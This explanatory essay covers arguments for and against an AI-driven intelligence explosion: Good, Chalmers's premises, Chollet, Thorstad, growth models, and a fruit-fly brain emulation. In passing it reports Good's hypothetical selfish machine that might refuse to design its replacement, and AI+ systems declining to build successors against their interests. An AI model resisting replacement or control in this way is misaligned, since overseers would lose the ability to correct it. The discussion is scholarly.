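# Substrate-Independent, Copyable, Self-Improving Intelligence as the Mechanism of a Singularity

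## What the proposed mechanism is

A technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and then drives change faster than people can follow or steer. The best-known argument for expecting one comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would design an even better machine. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". The phrase now covers any large acceleration of AI progress that AI itself drives, in which years of advances take months or less.

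Good's argument needs only a machine's skill at designing better machines. Later writers usually add two ordinary facts about software, which gives their mechanism three properties: machine minds can run on different hardware (substrate independence), their owners can copy them cheaply (copyability), and they can help design better machine minds (recursive self-improvement). Each property is fairly unremarkable on its own. A word processor runs on many kinds of computer and copies perfectly, and AI companies already use AI to write code for new AI systems. People dispute whether all three would hold for a mind as capable as a human researcher, and whether that would be enough for an intelligence explosion.

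### Three meanings of "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity goes to infinity. An example is the curve with height 1/(T − t), where t is the date in years and T is a fixed future date. Its height is 1 a year before T, 12 a month before and 365 a day before, and it passes every finite height before T. Some simple equations for AI that improves AI have solutions of this shape. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone working with such equations expects real capability to become infinite. They expect the model to stop fitting before T, when a limit it left out takes effect.

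Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used the word differently. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) described "a point where our models must be discarded". These models are people's ways of forecasting, which would fail because minds cleverer than the forecaster's would make the important decisions. Vinge thought that science-fiction writers had already felt this. They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years in the future, but their careful extrapolations now put it in the near future.

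Vinge expected rapid progress by analogy with evolution. Animals often adapt to problems no faster than natural selection works. Humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" simulations in their heads, and machines could run such simulations faster still. Vinge thought superhuman intelligence might come from computers, large networks, close links between people and machines, or biology. He relied mostly on the steady improvement of computer hardware for his forecast, and wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He also wrote that the forecast could fail if single neurons compute far more than most people believed. Hardware might then be ten orders of magnitude short of the brain, and its progress would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work. Processor clock speeds did stall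 at about that time, though total computing power kept rising as engineers ran more processors in parallel.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* did much to popularize the term, describes the singularity as a period of extremely fast technological change. In *Reinventing humanity*, an essay for The Futurist magazine, Kurzweil (2006) argued that people expect change to continue at its recent pace, although the pace itself doubles every decade. If so, the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. With the first decade at twice that rate, the second at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times in the tenth, the total is 20,460 years, about half of them from the last decade. Kurzweil expected AI to surpass the human level around 2029.

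A pace of progress that doubles every decade never becomes infinite, so this is not a mathematical singularity. The trend also doesn't require machines that design machines, since human inventors have produced it so far. Its weakness is that there is no agreed way to measure a "year of progress", and the doubling time comes from Kurzweil's own models.

In a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that people mix such ideas together. Although the mild versions support one another, the strong versions conflict. Someone who predicts the year 2099 by extending today's chip trends assumes that smarter-than-human minds will be predictable, which contradicts Vinge, and that they won't change the pace of progress, which contradicts Good. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers takes the core sense of the word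 to be Good's recursive process, in which machines build more intelligent machines, whether or not anything goes to infinity. The three properties are meant to explain that process.

### Weights, tokens and compute

Most of the AI systems in question are large language models. A language model is a neural network, a very long calculation that contains billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the developer's software runs text through the network, compares its predictions of what comes next with the actual text, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the predictions. Later rounds of training adjust the weights again, for example by rewarding correct solutions to problems. The weights store what the model has learned. When training ends, they are a very large but otherwise ordinary file, and a suitable computer that loads it can do everything the model can do.

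Models read and write text in pieces called tokens, and engineers measure a model's output by counting them. A thousand tokens come to roughly 750 English words.

Compute is the industry's term for computation as a quantity that one can buy. Training compute produces the weights. Running compute operates the finished model, and a company's supply of it limits how many tokens all the copies together can produce in a day. Experiment compute goes into testing research ideas, for instance by training two small models in different ways to see which does better. The same chips can often do any of these jobs, so a company that uses more of them for one has fewer for the others. A mind can therefore be cheap to copy but very expensive to train, and a large staff of AI researchers could have plenty of ideas but too few chips to test them.

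### Substrate independence

A process is substrate-independent if it depends on how its parts are organised and not on what they are made of. Chess is substrate-independent because the same position is checkmate whether people play with wooden pieces, by post or on a phone. Rain does depend on its material. Chalmers points out that a simulated rainstorm is not wet, although a simulated computer is still a computer.

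The weaker reading of the claim about minds concerns only capability: a system that can prove theorems on one kind of chip can prove them on another. Language models support this reading well, since companies already run the same weights on chips from several makers after some engineering work. The stronger reading is that consciousness would survive the move too. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, uses the term in the stronger sense and assumes the thesis, while granting that it is "not entirely uncontroversial". An intelligence explosion does not require the stronger reading to be true. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone, because systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they had experiences.

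Even if a mind could run on silicon, it is also unclear how much silicon it would need. Vinge describes a 1992 workshop whose participants generally accepted that minds can exist on nonbiological material. Some of them thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of 1,000 of the human brain, and most thought parity was ten to forty years away. *Energy requirements undermine substrate independence and mind-body functionalism*, a paper in Philosophy of Science, challenges substrate independence on energy grounds. This objection has some force even if only capability matters, because a mind might run on a given machine in principle but use so much power that nobody would run it.

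Portability is supposed to give a mind access to better machines. A portable mind can move to faster chips when they become available and to a bigger data centre when its owner builds one, whereas a brain stays in its body and works at the speed of its neurons.

### Copyability

A mind is copyable if someone can duplicate it exactly, with everything it has learned, for little more than the cost of running the copy. An accountant who has spent a month on a spreadsheet can send it to fifty colleagues in a minute, and every copy works as well as the original. The accountant's own skill can't be copied this way, so fifty more accountants would each need years of schooling. Kurzweil notes that people can share the patterns of brain connections that hold their knowledge only through slow, language-based communication. Sotala, in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*,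 lists copyability alongside the transfer of skills among the advantages that digital minds would have in working together.

Copying a person, unlike copying a file, raises a question of identity. Chalmers imagines that someone uploads Dave's brain to a computer and leaves the original unharmed, creating a DigiDave alongside the BioDave. BioDave will naturally think of DigiDave as a branchline copy, and Chalmers grants that even a perfect duplicate of someone need not be the same person. This hardly matters for the mechanism, because an employer can get two engineers' worth of work from two copies regardless of which has the better claim to be Dave.

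Copying would turn hardware into labour, because loading a trained model's weights onto additional chips would add another trained worker. Ord expresses the amount of AI labour as the compute available multiplied by the efficiency with which the AI uses it. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* also includes the hardware condition, stating that software reproduces quickly and exactly "provided computer hardware is available".

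### Recursive self-improvement

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help to make better AI systems, which are then better at that work, much as machinists have long used lathes to cut the parts for more accurate lathes. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) calls self-improving software a dream as old as computer science. Ord credits the current term to Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a book-length proposal for building AI that would treat people well.

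Yudkowsky called the starting point a "seed AI", an AI "designed for self-understanding, self-improvement, and recursive self-improvement". *Seed AI*, an entry on the web forum LessWrong, describes a program that rewrites its own source code without human intervention. The program might begin with minimal intelligence and reach or surpass the human level over many rounds of rewriting. Yudkowsky thought this improvement would most likely be extremely rapid, and advised safety-conscious designers to plan for it to take weeks or hours.

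Language models do not fit that picture well, because most of their skill is in weights produced by training and little is in code that anyone could rewrite line by line. Ord uses the term much more broadly. It covers AI that edits its own files and AI that builds an entirely new system, cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where AI does all of it, and gains that taper off. The weaker reading is therefore that AI assists its builders, which it now does, and the stronger is that AI needs no human builders. These readings differ greatly, because if people must still do a tenth of the work at human speed, the whole job can go at most ten times faster, however fast AI does the rest.

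Self-improvement is expected to turn labour into better minds. That labour can go into hardware as well as software. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, separate a loop that improves AI software from loops that improve chip technology and chip production. They expect the software loop to be automated first and to have the shortest delays, since training a new model takes less time than building a chip factory.

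### How the three combine

Suppose a company owns a program that does the work of one good engineer, solving ten design problems a year. (All the numbers here are invented.) On chips that run it five times as fast, it solves 50. Running 200 copies on such chips raises the total to 10,000. The company then uses the copies to design a new version, which solves twice as many problems per hour of running time. Two hundred copies of that version solve 20,000 problems a year, the output of 2,000 engineers. The gains multiply (5 × 200 × 2) because every copy has both the extra speed and the better design.

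If the program lacked only self-improvement, the company would have the output of 1,000 engineers. That is an enormous gain, but it happens once, and afterwards output grows only as fast as the company can buy chips or its human staff can improve the program. If the program lacked only copyability, the company would have one mind as productive as ten engineers. It could still improve itself, and Yudkowsky's default scenario does begin with a single seed AI, but at the start it would be one researcher in an industry of thousands. If the program lacked only substrate independence, it could not use the faster chips. The company would then have the output of at most 400 engineers, and only if it could build 200 machines of exactly the original kind. If the program depended on some feature of its first machine that nobody could reproduce, as a person depends on a particular brain, it could not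 be copied either, and the company would have the output of two engineers.

With everything in place, the company puts the 2,000 engineers' worth of labour into the next version. If quality doubles again, it has 4,000 engineers' worth. The next round may be faster because more labour goes into it, or slower because the easy improvements have already been made. Much of the mathematical work on intelligence explosions is about which effect is larger.

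The multiplication overstates the gain in some ways. Running copies faster and running more of them use the same compute, so a fixed set of chips may support only a fifth as many copies at five times the speed. The factor of five in the example therefore has to come from better hardware. Two hundred copies with the same training will also tend to have the same ideas, and neither their number nor their speed shortens an experiment that takes a week.

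Quality differs from the other factors, and the example may understate its effect. Vinge called a human-equivalent mind that only runs faster "weak superhumanity", and doubted that speed could substitute for a better mind. A dog's mind run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog time would probably not produce a single human insight. If that is right, portability and copying could fill a data centre with engineers without producing a mind more capable than an engineer's, and an improved mind could solve some problems that no number of fast copies of the old one could.

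## Good's ultraintelligent machine and Chalmers's argument for a singularity

Good (1965) made his argument in one paragraph of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a long paper about how brains and machines might store meaning. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

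Good was partly answering B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because people can make human brains more easily by having children. Good agreed that such a machine would not be worth the money, but argued that if engineers could build one, they could probably build an ultraintelligent machine "at double the cost". The paper gives no calculation to support "double". If going well past the human level cost a thousand times as much as reaching it, Bowden's advice might have been sound.

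In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined engineers who first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spend many times as much to reach that of a baby, and then only a small percentage more to reach "the baby Newton and better". They teach this machine its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that there was none. He also worried that a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it enlarge itself instead. He guessed the date would be 1978. By 1965 he said only that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not within the twentieth century. The dates were wrong, but he expected the machine to be a very large artificial neural network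 that would learn by reinforcement and handle ordinary language well, which fairly describes today's language models.

Even without a ceiling, the inference has gaps. Suppose people build the best machine they can, and it is better than they are at designing machines. It can then design a machine better than their best, and therefore better than itself. This is a good argument for one improvement, but it doesn't show how large that improvement would be or how long it would take, and the next one might be much smaller.

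Good also compares the machine with "any man", but no single person could build a modern computer from scratch. A machine could outdo every individual engineer and still get less done than the industry that built it. Copying the machine and running it on faster hardware would help to close that gap, but Good's inference includes neither.

### Chalmers's three steps

In 2010 Chalmers filled in much of this by writing the argument out as premises and a conclusion. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The premises are:

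1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long. Here "before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a successful ban.

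Chalmers supports his first premise with the idea of brain emulation. An emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. He reasons that the brain is a machine because its parts follow physical laws. He also argues that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that the emulation would be an AI. This argument assumes that a brain's intelligent behaviour is substrate-independent. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block argue that an emulation might behave like the brain and still have no mind. Thought experiments about replacing neurons one by one bear on that dispute, but the argument for a singularity does not depend on settling it.

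The physicist Roger Penrose raised a more difficult objection, that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that in that case engineers could build an artificial system that uses the same processes. His reply preserves the first premise but somewhat weakens the case for the wider mechanism, because nobody could load such a mind onto ordinary spare chips.

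Chalmers's second argument for the first premise is that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so people should be able to produce it much faster with foresight. But in 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, and he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhere over one half.

The second premise depends on how people make the first AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it so that it yields more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but people can't easily improve it to produce more intelligent children. Emulation is not obviously extendible either, because once a model behaves just like the brain it copies, making it more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent. Emulation therefore supports the first premise well but the second only a little, though emulations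 might still speed up the search for another method by running fast or in large numbers. Machine learning supports the second premise better because it looks much more extendible. Companies used it to build today's leading systems, and they improve the successors with more compute and better training.

### Why the gains must not shrink

The third premise is the intelligence explosion proper. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, AI₀ its creator, and δ the ratio of AI₁'s intelligence to AI₀'s. Chalmers claims that AI₁ can create an AI₂ that exceeds its own intelligence by at least the same ratio, that AI₂ can do the same, and so on. If δ is 1.1 and AI++ means a hundred times the human level, the machines would pass that level by the forty-ninth generation, since log 100 ÷ log 1.1 is about 48.3.

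Each step rests on an assumption that Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which says that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose a machine is 10% more intelligent than its maker and is the best its maker could build. If the thesis holds, the machine can build one that is at least 10% more intelligent than the best its maker could build, and so at least 10% more intelligent than itself.

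Without the thesis, every generation could improve on the last and the total gain could still be small. Chalmers gives the example of a 10% gain that leads to a 5% gain and then a 2.5% gain. The table compares that series with a steady 10% gain and a middle case in which the gain is 10% divided by the generation number (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on). Intelligence starts at 1 in each case.

| After generation | 10% every time | Each gain half the last | 10% divided by generation number |
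|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 1.20 | 1.22 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 | 1.33 |
| 50 | 117 | 1.21 | 1.56 |

With halving gains, intelligence never rises more than about 21.4% above its starting level, and most of that increase comes in the first four generations. In the middle case, intelligence eventually passes any given level, but it takes about 60 billion billion generations to reach a hundred times the starting level. A sceptic therefore only has to show that the gains shrink fast enough, not that machine intelligence has an upper limit.

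The thesis also doesn't specify how long each generation takes. Forty-nine generations take 49 years at one a year and about four years at one a month. Chalmers therefore adds a separate assumption that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than the brain. The ability to move a mind to better machines matters here too. Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can reach infinity in finite time only if the time for each round of improvement falls rapidly towards zero, which requires more than Chalmers's assumption about hardware.

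The argument also depends on what "10% more intelligent" means. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, such as a logarithmic one. A machine whose ability doubles every generation gains the same number of points each time on a logarithmic scale, so its percentage gains shrink. He therefore limits the argument to scales that fit ordinary judgements about who is more intelligent than whom. This restriction is reasonable, but ordinary judgements are little help in comparing two systems that are both far more intelligent than we are.

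Chalmers argues only briefly for proportionality. He suggests that a 10% gain in intelligence would probably bring intellectual breakthroughs, so the next gain might well be larger than 10%. He adds that Alan Turing and an average person differ relatively little in design ability, yet that difference led to a computer rather than nothing of importance.

### What could prevent an explosion

Chalmers sorts the ways the argument could fail into structural obstacles, correlation obstacles and manifestation obstacles.

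Chalmers considers three structural obstacles that could keep gains in the ability to design intelligence from compounding. Humans might already be near the upper limit of intelligence, though he thinks this unlikely because it would be surprising if evolution had stopped just there. Humans might be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves. Or returns might diminish, as in the halving series, which he regards as perhaps the most serious structural worry. Even so, he points out, a modest gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

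Correlation fails if the ability that explodes has little to do with the abilities people care about. For example, AI systems might keep getting better at programming without getting better at science or diplomacy. Chalmers shows that the argument can do without "general intelligence" if some ability G increases the power to create systems with more G, and if enough G brings more of the ability H that matters. This is plausible for programming and scientific reasoning. It is less plausible for wisdom or happiness, although good designers might be able to create wise or happy systems without being wise or happy themselves.

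Manifestation obstacles are the defeaters. A disaster or an energy shortage might halt progress, governments might forbid the work, or AI+ systems might decide that creating a successor was against their interests, much like Good's selfish machine. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was a failure of motivation. He asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the American government would try to prevent AI+, and the consensus was that it would not, because a foreign power might then develop AI+ first.

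A journal later published 26 commentaries on the paper. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers said he was mildly disappointed that none of them focused on the proportionality thesis, which he had named as perhaps the most promising place to attack his argument.

### Chollet: a mind depends on its surroundings

François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, published *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* in November 2017. He argued that the idea rests on a misunderstanding of both intelligence and how self-improving systems behave. Yudkowsky answered him almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

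Chollet first claims that general intelligence does not exist. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. In his view, intelligence is always specialized, as an octopus's is for being an octopus. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial and useless for setting limits to AI, and Yudkowsky used a coin to explain why. By Laplace's rule, the probability of heads after M heads and N tails is (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), so four heads and no tails give 5/6. If a coin lands heads 73% of the time, the rule's estimate soon approaches 73%, and it would approach 7% just as well for a coin with that bias. The rule does no better than guessing if every possible sequence of tosses is equally likely, but human learning would be useless in that world too. In our world, some methods work on far more problems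 than others, so I think this reply succeeds.

The second claim is that a mind's surroundings limit it more than its brain does. Chollet argues that if brainpower decided everything, people with exceptional IQs would be solving the great unsolved problems and taking over the world. Yudkowsky replies that human brains are all nearly the same, and that nobody has seen what a brain a hundred times larger could do. A chimpanzee that judged what minds can do by the cleverest chimpanzee would have ruled out the Moon landing. This shows that the range of human ability is a poor guide to what machines could do, but it isn't evidence that the returns to a better machine mind would be high.

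Chollet's third claim addresses the gap in Good's "any man". He argues that a whole civilisation builds AI, with its books, computers and many thousands of specialists, so a single AI could no more build a better AI than a single person could. MIRI's counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go in three days by playing against itself and surpassed everything that people had learned about the game. But a program can play millions of games of Go quickly, and the winner of each is clear at once, whereas much of AI research is slower and harder to score. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describes an experiment in which AI agents tackled research questions from unpublished human papers, and the human researchers graded the results. The agents could set up the engineering, but they kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed. Later agents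 may do better than those of mid-2026, but the experiment shows that success at Go is weak evidence of an ability to do research.

Finally, Chollet observes that self-improving systems are common and do not explode. Science produces tools for better science, yet he says its progress has been roughly linear. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent science and blames human institutions, but points to the world economy, which has grown exponentially. The economy does show that real systems can sustain exponential growth. But it is hardly a precedent for an explosion, because at around 3% a year it takes more than two decades to double.

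The results of 2025 and 2026 have made some of Chollet's assumptions outdated. He described the AI of 2017 as "hyper specialized in extremely narrow tasks", such as playing Go or classifying images. A single language model now writes software, proves theorems and answers medical questions, and it learned to do so without a body or a childhood. Chollet has since turned to studying how well AI handles tasks unlike any it has seen. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, report that the best entry in their 2025 contest solved 24% of a private set of such puzzles. Chollet also expected people to develop superhuman AI collectively "over centuries", which now looks far too slow. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's staff wrote all the code themselves from 2021 to 2023, and that agents have since begun to write and edit entire files.

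Chollet's point about civilisation has held up better. Language models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and they still depend on chip factories and on people working with them. In Chalmers's terms, Chollet's objection to general intelligence concerns correlation, and the evidence has weakened that objection. His stronger objection is to proportionality. If data, equipment and experiments limit AI design, a more intelligent designer will not be proportionately better at it.

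### Thorstad: growth slows down

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants most of what Chollet disputes. He accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level, but he doubts the growth that is supposed to follow. He defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that the intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds the human level by orders of magnitude. Even doubling every two years, intelligence would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, so many advocates assume faster growth, including growth to infinity in finite time. Thorstad thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. He cites a 1960 model in which world population, then growing faster than exponentially, reached infinity by 2026.

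Thorstad's main reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find as the easier ones are used up. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip between 1971 and 2014, but their research productivity fell eighteen-fold, and they made up the difference with more researchers and money. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same decline because the problems themselves get harder, whoever works on them. He adds that a single slow step can hold up a whole process, and that chips are running into limits of energy, cost and atomic size.

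Thorstad also attacks Chalmers's evidence for proportionality directly. The Turing example comes from a single moment at the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. The rate of return at that moment is no evidence that the same rate will hold over dozens of generations. The example also conflates intelligence with the ability to design intelligence. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and yet unable to design a computer. Both criticisms seem right, and they leave Chalmers with a possible mechanism but very little evidence about its strength.

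Thorstad's argument about measurement is weaker. He notes that computing power has grown exponentially while performance at chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction has improved only linearly, and he says no one has offered a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. But the Elo ratings used for chess and Go are logarithmic. Every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Chalmers's problem of rescaling therefore applies to Thorstad's argument too.

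Diminishing returns do not rule out accelerating growth. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, agree that Good's "unquestionably" was too strong, and work out when growth would accelerate. They ask how much a 1% rise in software efficiency would change the speed of further improvement. Efficiency doubles when developers need only half the training compute to reach a given level of capability. Part of the effect is direct, since past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. The rest comes through AI, because better software makes models more capable, and more capable models find improvements faster. If the two effects add up to more than 1%, growth accelerates even without more human labour or compute.

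Suppose, with invented numbers, that the direct effect is 0.6%. On its own, this would mean that growth slows down, as in Thorstad's examples. Now suppose that 1% more efficiency makes models 0.7% more capable, and that each 1% of capability speeds up discovery by 0.8%. This second effect is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56%, which brings the total to 1.16%, so growth accelerates even though ideas are getting harder to find. We can't tell from the history of drugs or farming whether this will happen with AI, because a new drug does not help to discover the next one in the way a better AI model might. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks still applies, because a shortage of chips or human judgement could weaken the second effect.

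Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimate that, for growth to sustain its own acceleration, each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They put the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents came into use. On that estimate, Thorstad was right that the loop is not yet strong enough, but the figure has been rising, and they do not rule out that it will cross the threshold soon. Their measurement is also local, and is as little evidence about the fiftieth generation as Turing's computer was. A weaker intelligence explosion, in which AI compresses some years of progress into months and progress then slows, would not have to last that many generations.

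## A fruit fly's brain run on a computer

Chalmers's first argument for human-level AI was that people will eventually emulate a brain. This requires that another material can reproduce what a brain does, which nobody can yet test on a human. The best test so far uses the adult fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*, whose brain is the largest that researchers have mapped in full. The fly's brain is about the size of a poppy seed and has roughly 140,000 neurons, enough for the fly to learn and to remember places.

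A computer model can reproduce a brain's outputs without reproducing the processes that cause them. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call such a model a simulation, and reserve "emulation" for a model that produces the same outputs from the same internal causes. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

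### From a dead fly to a wiring map

A connectome is a complete wiring map of a nervous system. To make one, neuroscientists harden a dead animal's brain with chemicals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Software lines up the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice. People then correct the places where the software has split one neuron in two or joined two together.

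*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald et al., 2024) presents the fly's connectome, built from existing images of one female's brain. One program found about 50 million synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. Another program estimated from the images which signalling chemical each neuron releases. Hundreds of scientists and a worldwide community of proofreaders spent six years on the map, according to the McGovern Institute at MIT.

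The map shows which neurons touch and at how many points, but not how strongly a synapse acts, how a neuron responds to its inputs, or what state the fly was in when it died. Anyone who wants to run the map has to get that information from somewhere else.

### The simplified neuron

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, filled the gaps with one of the simplest models of a neuron that biologists take seriously, the "leaky integrate-and-fire" model. A neuron keeps a voltage across its outer membrane and sends out a brief pulse, called a spike, when the voltage passes a threshold. In the model, every neuron rests at −52 millivolts and spikes at −45. Two equations describe what happens in between:

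dv/dt = (g − (v − v_rest)) / 20 ms

dg/dt = −g / 5 ms

Here v is the voltage and g is the input from other neurons. When an upstream neuron spikes, then 1.8 milliseconds later g changes by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between the two neurons. It rises if the upstream neuron's neurotransmitter excites its targets and falls if it inhibits them. Meanwhile g fades and v leaks back towards its resting value. After a spike, v returns to −52 millivolts and the neuron cannot spike again for 2.2 milliseconds.

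Suppose one spike arrives through 100 synapses at a resting neuron. It raises g by 27.5 millivolts, but g fades before the membrane voltage can fully respond, so the voltage rises by only about 4.3 of the 7 millivolts needed to fire. A single spike would have to arrive through about 160 synapses to make the neuron fire. With fewer synapses, several spikes have to arrive close together in time.

The synapse counts in the model come from the map, the direction of each effect from the estimated chemicals, and the electrical constants from earlier work on flies. The 0.275 millivolts is the only number that Shiu and colleagues were free to choose. They filled the remaining gaps by assuming that all neurons have the same electrical properties, whatever their shape, and that none spikes unless something stimulates it. The model leaves out hunger and other internal states, direct electrical connections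 between neurons, and slow chemical signals that spread beyond a synapse. Its connections never change, so it can't learn.

### How the predictions fared in living flies

When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. Shiu and colleagues stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and watched MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the largest part of the proboscis. MN9 fired in every run, but in only one run out of 100 when they randomly shuffled the connection strengths. So the result depends on the fly's actual wiring, not just on the network's size and its mixture of strong and weak connections.

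They then checked the model against living flies with optogenetics, which involves genetically altering chosen neurons so that light switches them on or off. In the largest test, they activated 106 types of neuron one at a time, in the model and in flies, to see which would extend the proboscis.

| | Flies extended the proboscis | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
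| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

The model was right for 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. This figure somewhat overstates the model's skill, because most types do nothing to the proboscis and answering "no extension" every time would have scored 87%. Ten of the model's eleven positive predictions were correct, which is more impressive. Across all 164 testable predictions, 91% agreed with the experiments. Excluding the large screen, the figure was 84%.

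Some of the model's correct predictions were new to biology. One group of taste neurons, labelled Ir94e, was thought to attract flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that activating them would suppress feeding on weak sugar but not on strong sugar, and real flies behaved that way. In a separate circuit that controls cleaning of the antennae, two groups of touch neurons connect directly to the same cell, with 103 and 78 synapses respectively. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate the cell, and recordings from flies confirmed this, although the synapse counts alone suggest that both groups should activate it. The second group probably has a weaker effect because it also excites neurons that inhibit the cell.

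The model's failures mostly come from things it is known to leave out. A cell type named Phantom triggers feeding in real flies, probably by silencing a neuron that holds the response back. In the model no neuron is active at rest, so Phantom has nothing to silence. Another type, Usnea, matters for feeding in real flies but had little effect in the model. When the team blocked the processing of neuropeptides (small signalling proteins) in Usnea cells, flies behaved as if Usnea were switched off, so Usnea seems to work through neuropeptide signalling, which the model doesn't include.

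This is good evidence that some of what a fly's brain does depends on its organisation and can run on a computer. But it covers feeding and grooming, two short paths from sensation to movement that biologists already understood fairly well. The team expected the model to do poorly on circuits with a lot of background inhibition or slow chemical signalling, and didn't test learning. *Connectomes*, a review of the field, describes such a simulation as "a twin of the wiring" rather than of the living brain.

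### The same model on different chips

Shiu and colleagues ran their model on an ordinary computer. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) moved it to Intel's Loihi 2, a neuromorphic chip laid out somewhat like nervous tissue. The chip has many small cores, each with its own memory, that exchange messages only when one of their model neurons spikes. The whole network fitted on 12 chips.

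The chips use whole-number arithmetic, so to move the model onto them, the team rounded values and capped the 1,091 strongest connections. They also changed how the artificial sugar signal enters the network. In ten runs of the sugar experiment, most neurons fired at close to their original rates, but some consistently fired too fast or too slowly. The team then made the same changes on a conventional computer and got the same deviations, which shows that the adjustments caused them rather than the chips.

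An ordinary computer took 4.4 seconds to simulate one second of the sugar experiment. The neuromorphic chips took 0.054 seconds, so the simulation ran about 19 times faster than a living fly's brain. But only about 0.3% of the neurons were active in that experiment. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate from the fly's oxygen use that its neurons could average at most about four spikes a second. When Wang and colleagues made every neuron spike five times a second, the chips took 0.95 seconds to simulate one second, so a fully active fly brain might run at roughly its natural speed. Wang and colleagues also saved memory by letting neurons share stored connections. This works only because the connections never change, so a simulated brain that learned would need more memory.

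The October 2026 paper *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* treats the fly result as strong evidence that chips like Loihi-2 can support realistic wiring at this scale. The fly result is also a clear case of substrate independence, but only the model moved from one substrate to another. Almost all of the missing detail had already been lost when researchers turned the tissue into equations.

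### Giving the model a body

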